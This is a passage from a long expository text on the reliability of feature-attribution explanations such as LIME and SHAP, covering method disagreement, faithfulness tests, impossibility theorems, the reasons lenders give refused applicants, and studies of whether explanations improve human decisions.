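Here f_m(x) is the probability that member m of a set of models assigns to the predicted class. In a random forest, the members are the individual trees, so making the prediction already produces these probabilities. Boosted trees do not provide them directly, so Mikriukov and colleagues train a separate random forest on the same data and use that forest's uncertainty.

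If U(x) exceeds a threshold, the firm can either use a more thorough explanation method or postpone the explanation. They ran LIME with 5,000 queries per case, while their uncertainty estimate for a neural network needs 50. Postponing half of all explanations therefore reduces the total number of queries to about 51% of the number needed to explain every case.

To test the warning, Mikriukov and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the inputs of a random forest and counted an explanation as stable if its ranking of features stayed similar. They then postponed the most uncertain half of the cases. How many explanations were stable to begin with can be calculated from their precision and recall figures.

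| Dataset | Stable among all cases | Stable among the half kept | Stable explanations postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The check works very well on beans and rice, where the forest's uncertainty is low for most cases and high for a few. On wine, a quarter of the explanations that pass are still unstable. The wine quality scores are people's subjective ratings, and Mikriukov and colleagues think this leaves the model moderately uncertain about almost every case. A firm can check for this problem in advance by measuring how much its model's uncertainty varies between cases.

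The table probably overstates how well the method works, because the test pooled ten levels of noise and measured uncertainty after adding the noise. Heavier noise raises uncertainty and also changes the rankings, so the method may have succeeded partly by recognising which inputs had been altered most. A stricter test compared cases at the same noise level, using the uncertainty of the original inputs. Explanations were still clearly least stable in the most uncertain third, so the relationship between uncertainty and instability is real.

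These explanations came from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models that uses no random sampling. The unstable rankings therefore reflect how erratically the forest behaves around a case, which BayesLIME's intervals were not designed to measure. The results were weaker with LIME and a neural network. On the wine data, postponing the most uncertain half of the cases slightly lowered the average agreement between rankings, from 0.747 to 0.725.

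Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that low uncertainty goes with faithful explanations. When they replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, the predictions moved much further in low-uncertainty cases. But a model tends to be confident in those cases, so its output can drop further whichever features are replaced. Replacing random features in the same cases would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

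An American lender cannot postpone the doubtful half, because every refused applicant must receive reasons. It could use the check to decide which refusals deserve a more thorough explanation or a human review. The main experiments identify unstable explanations but do not test whether a method that uses more computation improves them. If the forest treats near-identical applicants differently, a more thorough explanation will describe that behaviour more precisely, but fixing it requires changing the model.

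## Is there one correct explanation to be uncertain about?

A credible interval is a range for a quantity that has a true value. "The importance of high debt" in the lender's model could mean at least three such quantities. Removing the debt lowers the applicant's refusal probability by 0.50, the same change would lower it by 0.30 if her job history were long, and the Shapley value is 0.40. An analyst can calculate all three exactly, so the differences between them are not uncertainty, and an interval around one of them may not contain the others. This matters in practice because people who explain models usually run several methods, which often give different answers.

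### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards approving it. This person would have trusted the model's prediction only with the first explanation.

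All but one of the 25 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose one method gives debt 0.40, short job history 0.20, income −0.10 and age 0.05, while another gives 0.25, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 for the same features. The first four measures in the table compare the top three features, and the last two compare all four.

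| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both lists contain | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.8 |
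| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

The two explanations agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another, so saying that methods "mostly agree" means little without naming the measure.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on COMPAS records, German credit data, news articles and photographs, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP. The other four use the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output as each feature changes. The simplest reports the slope itself, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient×Input multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one, then multiplies it by the feature's change along that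 path.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top image patches, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. Some of the higher scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. On COMPAS, for example, feature agreement could not fall below 60%, because the comparison used the top five of seven features and any two lists of five share at least three.

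Random sampling explains little of the disagreement between explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and on COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 possible sets of features, which gives exact Shapley values. The methods still disagreed, even though an interval for sampling error would have had almost no width.

They suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so different methods may arrive at different false explanations. That may be part of the answer, but it assumes that a single true explanation exists. Their results also fit a simpler account, which is that the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Take a model whose score is 3a + b,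 and a case with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. Gradient×Input gives 0.3 for a and 2 for b, so b ranks first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient measures how fast the score would change with each feature, while Gradient×Input measures how much each feature contributes to the score.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient×Input 7.0%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with their own intuition (32%). Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The samples are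 small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because an explanation that exposes a fault in a model will often look wrong.

### Agreement is not correctness

A developer can also train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this by having training minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

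The disagreement term falls as the correlation between two explanations of the same case rises, and λ sets the term's weight relative to accuracy. The researchers trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, using the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanations. On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, agreement improved while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets, the networks still predicted better than a linear model.

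The methods might have agreed only because they had all become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random columns to the data and counted how often a random column appeared among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this rate fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1%. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%. The explanations had therefore not turned into noise. The test could not show more than that, because there was no known correct explanation to compare them with.

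Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus does not by itself make a model more interpretable. It also does not make an explanation right for a given purpose. In the lender's example, the equal-weight line with an intercept and the Shapley calculation both give 0.40 for debt, but both include cases unlike this applicant's in their averages.

This kind of training also replaces the model, so it can't settle why an earlier model refused an applicant. It is more useful to a lender building a new model. If most explanation methods would give the same main reason, the lender's choice of method matters less.

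### Three tests of faithfulness

The two people who turned to a fidelity measure had the sensible idea of testing each explanation against the model and keeping the most faithful one. Shanklin and colleagues show why this may not settle the matter. They begin with three widely used criteria. In the formulas, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, φ is the list of importances, and R is a short list of features the explanation singles out, such as its top two.

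infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Infidelity measures how far off the importances are in predicting the change in score when someone alters the input by an amount I, so lower is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the listed features remain, so lower is also better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those features are removed, so higher is better.

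Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model with four features, A to D, in which the three criteria conflict. The model outputs a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing only A lowers the score by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. The table compares three explanations of the same output.

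| Importances of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20, so it has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness. The example is artificial, but the model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

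Better measurement may not make the three criteria agree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they measure different things because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are true, but a list of importances doesn't specify what is being claimed. "A: 12" could mean that removing feature A lowers the score by 12, that A matters most, or that A belongs to a group of features sufficient for the result. Someone has to choose a meaning before anyone can check whether the explanation is faithful.

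They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form to show where the choices lie. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Once these are fixed, an explanation can be plainly right or wrong, so some explanations are better than others. A report that calls an explanation "85% faithful" should therefore also state the test and why it suits the intended use.

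### How a bank proposed to choose its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants. Under the official commentary on the rule, the stated reasons must describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the commentary prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

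Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

1. The lender groups related inputs into factors that it can name in a letter. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. It calculates the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, in log-odds of default.
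4. It divides that difference among the factors by their Shapley values, using the reference values for factors that are absent.
5. It names the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile can change the main reason given for a refusal, even in a simple model. Suppose the effects of a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add together. Compared with someone who only just qualified, the short history might add 0.5 to the log-odds of refusal and the credit use 0.8. Compared with a very strong applicant, they might add 2.0 and 1.0. Heavy credit use is the main reason in the first comparison and the short history is in the second, although both calculations are exact.

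Shanklin and colleagues think a profile close to the approval line is better, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and help her see where she fell short. One of the two example methods in the commentary also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a profile near the line, although its published illustration uses a favourable one at the 75th percentile of each input.

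How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In another of their examples, a short credit history and heavy credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, independently. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

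Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor would seem to have no effect, although together they cause the entire penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. They ask a lender that divides joint effects to justify doing so for the people who will read the notice. Narrower credible intervals would not help the lender decide whether to divide them, because the shares of 2 and the effect of 4 are already known exactly.

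### What the impossibility theorems say

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods defined by two properties, a loan applicant cannot always tell from a feature's importance which way to change that feature.

- **Completeness:** the importances add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the reference data.
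- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's importance is what the method would give for that feature's function by itself.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine whatever local behaviour the user wants to detect with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this. The feature must also be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the reference data must include values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about.

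The theorem concerns a person who sees only the importances and must decide between two descriptions of the model near this case, such as "a higher income raises the refusal probability" and "a higher income lowers it". Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the model fits one description, and sensitivity is the chance when it fits the other, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

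specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "raises" gives 1 for one and 0 for the other, so the total is 1 either way. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule for reading the importances can guarantee a total above 1.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, such as income. Suppose an applicant's refusal probability is 0.30 and the average over the reference data is 0.20. By completeness, the importance of income must be 0.10. The refusal probability could fall as income rises above hers in one model and rise in another, and both models could still average 0.20 because they can differ at incomes far from hers. Anyone who sees only the 0.10 must respond in the same way to both. If they answer "rises" with probability t, they are right with probability t for the model where it rises and 1 − t for the other, and these add up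 to 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model that ignores the other features must still give income 0.10.

This construction bends the curve for only one feature, so it works even for an additive model. But anyone can look at that model's curve and see which way it slopes near the applicant. The theorem limits what a user can learn from the importance, so a user who can examine the model in other ways may still find the answer.

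The result affects BayesSHAP because BayesSHAP puts intervals around estimates of Shapley values. Even if an interval of 0.10 ± 0.01 for income is perfectly calibrated, the applicant may be unable to tell from it whether earning more would help. In general, one also cannot infer from a Shapley value at or near zero that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this inference, taking values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to survival.

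### Whether real models behave this badly

Requiring a guarantee to cover the least favourable model may be too strict, since training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a proof and experiments. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sign of the feature's importance disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models in a very simple family of curved one-feature models. For the experiments, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets.

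The experiments varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with the importances. They tested whether the importances predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether they predicted that the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because each feature was a single pixel rather than a patch. The experiments also used an unusual version of LIME that suited a question about small changes, because it added a little noise to the inputs instead of switching features off.

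The theorems do not rule out correct explanations in every case. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the model is smooth at a given point, the plain gradient is always correct there for a small enough change in one feature. The theorem does not cover LIME, but LIME has no comparable guarantee of its own. Features with only two possible values, such as the lender's high or ordinary debt, also fall outside the stated assumptions. A Shapley value is still a correct measure of a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average, but it is risky to read it as a measure of anything else.

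### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model about it. An applicant who asks whether she would have got the loan without her missed payments needs one query, with those payments removed. The answer is a fact about the model and has no sampling error.

Other questions take more queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feature that should be irrelevant has any influence within a distance δ of its present value. The auditor can try n random values in that range and look for a change. If the influence reaches at least ε somewhere, and the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting it is

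1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries detect the influence about 92% of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features may act in combination. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The guarantee does not hold for boosted trees, because their outputs jump at each split and no limit L exists. An auditor could miss a narrow jump between two tested values.

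Direct queries still require someone to decide what replaces a missed payment and whether the applicant's other records should change with it. But these choices are easier to state in plain language than a proximity kernel is, and the applicant can dispute them.

### Who gets to choose

When several explanations are defensible, whoever chooses the method has some control over what the recipient learns. Lenders can choose among many settings, including some that look purely technical, such as whether to group related features. Suppose three measures of credit history each contribute 1.2 to an applicant's log-odds of refusal, and her income contributes 2. Income is the main reason for the refusal if the lender lists the three measures separately, but credit history is the main reason, at 3.6, if the lender groups them.

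Shanklin and colleagues, citing 2022 work by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, say this ambiguity lets a provider select explanations that are difficult to contest. Without lying, a lender that would rather not draw attention to a factor can try several reference profiles and keep one that ranks the factor third when the explanation lists only two. This would undercut one purpose of American notices, which Congress required partly because lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate.

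The discretion has limits, because an explanation that misreports the result of its own calculation is false under any method, and a factor that dominates the decision will usually rank first whatever the settings. Human loan officers also choose which reasons to mention, but a lender with software can compare thousands of alternative explanations before sending one, and the applicant sees only the one sent. Even the rule that an explanation should not name a factor the model ignores depends on the settings. Bilodeau and colleagues point to earlier work showing that one version of SHAP, which fills in missing features according to their correlations, can give such a factor a large value.

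Shanklin and colleagues want lenders to report which test of faithfulness they use and why. That would help most if lenders had to fix the method, the reference profile and the grouping before explaining any decisions, so that they could not adjust them for an awkward case. An auditor could then rerun the explanations of past refusals under other reasonable settings and count how often the main reason changed. If it changed in 2% of cases, the choice of settings would hardly matter, but if it changed in 40%, the lender would still have most of its discretion and should have to defend its choice.

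### A faithful explanation does not explain the world

Even when the question is fixed and the answer is exact, an explanation describes the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) criticise the reasoning scientists use when they treat an explanation as a finding about nature. Scientists reason that if a model predicts a phenomenon well, and a faithful explanation shows which features the model relies on, then those features must be part of how the phenomenon works.

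They object that neither check tests how the phenomenon works. Testing reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and testing faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. The inference would therefore fail even with a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. A model could forecast storms accurately from barometer readings, and an explanation could correctly show that it relies on the barometer, but nobody could prevent a storm by adjusting the needle. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia models was similar, because the lower risk came from extra care and not from asthma.

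Some philosophers hold that a model's record of accurate prediction is enough to justify beliefs based on it. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for beliefs about mechanisms. They allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but a hypothesis needs support from outside the model, such as established theory, similar systems whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

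The argument is about scientific models, and it matters less for someone like CK, who wanted to know what a firm's system had done with her data, than for a doctor. An explanation that gives asthma a negative importance may describe the model correctly, but a doctor who wants to change a patient's treatment because of it needs clinical evidence that asthma has that effect.

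## Do explanations, with or without stated uncertainty, improve people's decisions?

Explanations are supposed to help loan officers and doctors make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and recording what they decide. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different outcomes.

### Trust, understanding, agreement and correct decisions

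Trust is a person's belief that the model is right, which studies usually measure by asking for a rating. Understanding is knowing how the model works, for instance well enough to predict its output for a new case. Agreement is how often a person's decision matches the model's advice. None of these guarantees a correct decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers often confuse different notions of interpretability. They proposed measuring separately whether people can predict a model's output, how far they depart from its advice, and whether they notice its mistakes.

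In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), participants judged seven loan recommendations using charts in the styles of SHAP, LIME and other software, all with the same feature importances. The study found that when a model is biased, people who understand it better trust it less. A lender that chose its charts by trust ratings might therefore pick the ones that make bias hardest to notice.

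Over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong, can increase even as decisions improve. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations he follows (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations he follows (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

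The explanations add four correct decisions but raise over-reliance from 50% to 70%. If the model were right only half the time and his habits stayed the same, explanations would lower his correct decisions from 65 to 60. A study therefore has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so its participants could have improved just by agreeing more.

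### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan used both sound and faulty advice in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

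Participants judged two cases unaided and six with a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas the model had relied on. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%.

| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
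| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When clinicians used the biased model, adding heat maps raised their accuracy by about 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

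*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The heat maps could have warned clinicians, but only if they noticed the highlighted bone, connected it with age and concluded that the model was using age as a shortcut. A sentence saying that age had raised the estimate most would have required fewer steps of reasoning, but the study did not test one.

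An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used models about as accurate as the participants, so each might catch the other's errors. People did better with the model's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

### Later evidence from medicine, credit and justice

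A more recent medical study found that explanations helped modestly on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews the wider literature, in which only eight of 51 studies had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. Nearly all the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from heat maps was not statistically significant.

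Wrong AI advice remains the main danger. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, found that wrong advice made clinicians' decisions substantially worse and that clinicians often could not tell it from good advice. Explanations had mixed effects and sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

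A much larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI.

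The gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Explanations could also have produced this result by merely persuading people to follow the AI. In decision tasks the AI was on average clearly better than people, so following it more often would have improved their results. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about showing a list of feature importances beside a credit score.

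Evidence about credit is thinner. Cau and Spano ran controlled studies of loan approval and job screening that compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor, ahead of the type of explanation. If a lender displays a badly calibrated confidence score, fixing it may help more than improving the charts that explain the decision.

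*Guided By AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Seeing how much each feature contributed to a prediction helped them recognise the model's uncertainty and adjust their trust. This is encouraging, but predicting reoffending in an experiment is very different from deciding whether to release someone.

### Catching errors, persuading, or making an answer easier to check

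Some researchers hold that explanations help people catch a model's errors. Their best evidence comes from cases where the model was wrong and people still improved. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When their own judgment and the AI's prediction were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them towards the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect advice. With explanations, they were better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice.

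The opposing view is that explanations mainly persuade. The result from Bansal and colleagues supports this view, and so does *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024). Participants were fairly confident in the classifier when it was right, with or without explanations, but when it was wrong, they tended to be more confident the more explanation they were given. The study links this to a psychological finding that explaining a hypothesis makes people more confident that it is true.

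Both sets of results make sense if an explanation helps only when it makes the answer easier to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. The AI recommended an answer and sometimes supported it with a path that went through a wall. One version of the explanation stopped just after the wall, and another highlighted the crossing in blue. People over-relied less when the mistake was easier to see, and they did not follow the AI when they knew it was wrong. The groups shown these two versions had only 16 and 15 participants, but the study drew on larger earlier experiments that linked harder explanations to more over-reliance.

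This third account fits the evidence best, and it suggests that feature importances won't help much. Anyone can trace a path through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but a loan officer can't tell from "missed payments: 2 points" whether the applicant will repay. He can check only whether the missed payments are hers and whether they are a sensible factor to use. The heat maps in Jabbour's study had the same limitation, since highlighting a patch of bone didn't help a clinician diagnose the lungs.

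Arguments against a model's prediction can also prompt people to check it. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants who saw arguments both for and against a prediction over-relied on the model less than those who saw only a supporting argument, with no significant loss of accuracy. They also agreed with the model less often overall. Listing the positive and negative features from a single explanation, which is roughly what a standard LIME or SHAP chart does, worked significantly less well.

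Timing matters too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that showing a counter-explanation only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing one every time helped less, and in one task it left high-trust users worse off than showing none. People may stop reading a warning or a credible interval if it appears on every case.

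### Showing people how uncertain an explanation is

Few experiments have tested showing people the uncertainty of an explanation. The masked-digit study by Slack and colleagues did not use the intervals. The closest test is *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), in which people recruited online accepted or rejected wines. A system estimated each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, two of them imprecise, and listed how many points each measurement added to or subtracted from its estimate.

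One version of the list gave each contribution with a margin of error, such as −0.1 ± 1.0, and this range was meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. The margins reflected measurement errors. BayesLIME's intervals could be shown in the same format, but they reflect the random choice of perturbations.

Participants made no better decisions with the margins than without them, and they took longer, at 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3. Their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves did not change significantly either. These participants could read the numbers, because they had passed a screening quiz. Only 147 of the 270 people who attempted the survey passed the quiz and finished. Wang and colleagues had dropped a graphical version because many people in a pilot could not learn to read it.

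Twelve interviews with students and a graduate suggest why correct margins may not lead to better decisions. One woman believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the system estimated its effect at −0.1, with a margin of 1.0. She took the uncertainty as a reason to keep her own view and raised her estimate of the wine's score by a full point. Some participants considered only the worst end of a range. Others thought the whole system had become less certain, although the margins only broke down the uncertainty already shown for the total score.

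Another version of the system shrank the contributions of the two imprecise measurements and moved some of their weight to the others. Participants made 13.9 correct decisions out of 15 with it, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary list, though the study's summary table does not mark this difference as significant. The system's score was on the correct side of the pass mark in every case, so copying it always gave the right decision, and participants who saw the adjusted list gave scores closer to the system's. Persuasion may therefore explain this gain too. In a refusal notice, this adjustment would understate a factor that the model had used because the lender had measured it badly.

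Direct evidence is scarce, so the next best evidence comes from studies that showed people the uncertainty of a prediction. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included an uncertainty band, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. The band frustrated them but did not significantly change their overall rating of the tool. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which showing a confidence percentage hardly affected how much people relied on a model.

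*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gave five medical experts uncertainty scores for a model that classified blood cells. The experts still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the researchers then added an explanation of what made the model uncertain, the experts became less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but the study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low scores. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but the last result is to be expected, because a low uncertainty score gives no sign that a prediction is wrong.

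These studies show that stated uncertainty can change how confident people feel, but they give no good reason to expect that adding a ± margin to each feature's importance will improve a loan officer's decisions. An importance and its margin are also harder to interpret than a confidence score, because the officer must first know what the importance measures.

### When two features' intervals overlap

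Suppose the earlier estimates, 2.0 points of risk for an applicant's missed payments and 1.8 for her recent change of address, each have a 95% interval of ±0.5. The loan officer wants to know which factor is the main reason the applicant was refused, but the two intervals mostly overlap.

Overlap alone doesn't show which factor ranks first, because the uncertainty of the difference depends on how the errors in the two estimates are related. If the errors are independent, the difference is 0.2 ± 0.7, and there is about a 71% probability that missed payments rank first. If the errors usually go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9, the difference is 0.2 ± 0.22 and the probability is about 96%. Two separate error bars don't show this correlation, so the software should do the calculation and state the result in words.

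It should also reduce the uncertainty before asking anyone to interpret it. Cutting each margin to 0.1 would take about 25 times as many queries. With independent errors, the difference would then be 0.2 ± 0.14, and the order would be fairly clear. If that many queries are practical, the loan officer never needs to see the overlap. If the order is still unclear, the display should list the two factors as joint main reasons instead of ranking them by a difference of 0.2.

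He also needs something he can check. The software can query the model with the missed payments removed, with the change of address removed, and with both removed. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 12% or more, and her risk falls from 14% to 11.7% without the missed payments but only to 12.6% without the change of address. Removing the missed payments alone would then turn the refusal into an approval, so he can examine that record first, even though the importances didn't settle which factor ranked higher. The display should link to the dates and amounts of those payments so that he can see whether they belong to her.

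Applicants may benefit from the same kind of statement. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importances with two kinds of counterfactual, one naming a single value that would change the outcome and one naming a range of values. With a range, an applicant might learn that any income between €2,400 and €3,000 would have led to approval. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. These ranges are unrelated to credible intervals.

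Some disagreements between explanations come from the choice of method, so more queries won't resolve them. In a case study on German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP and LIME both gave negative importances to several middle and older age groups, while KernelSHAP put them close to zero. It recommends marking such results as uncertain instead of forcing them into a single explanation. Telling a loan officer that the methods disagree about age is more honest than showing a narrow interval from whichever method the lender uses.

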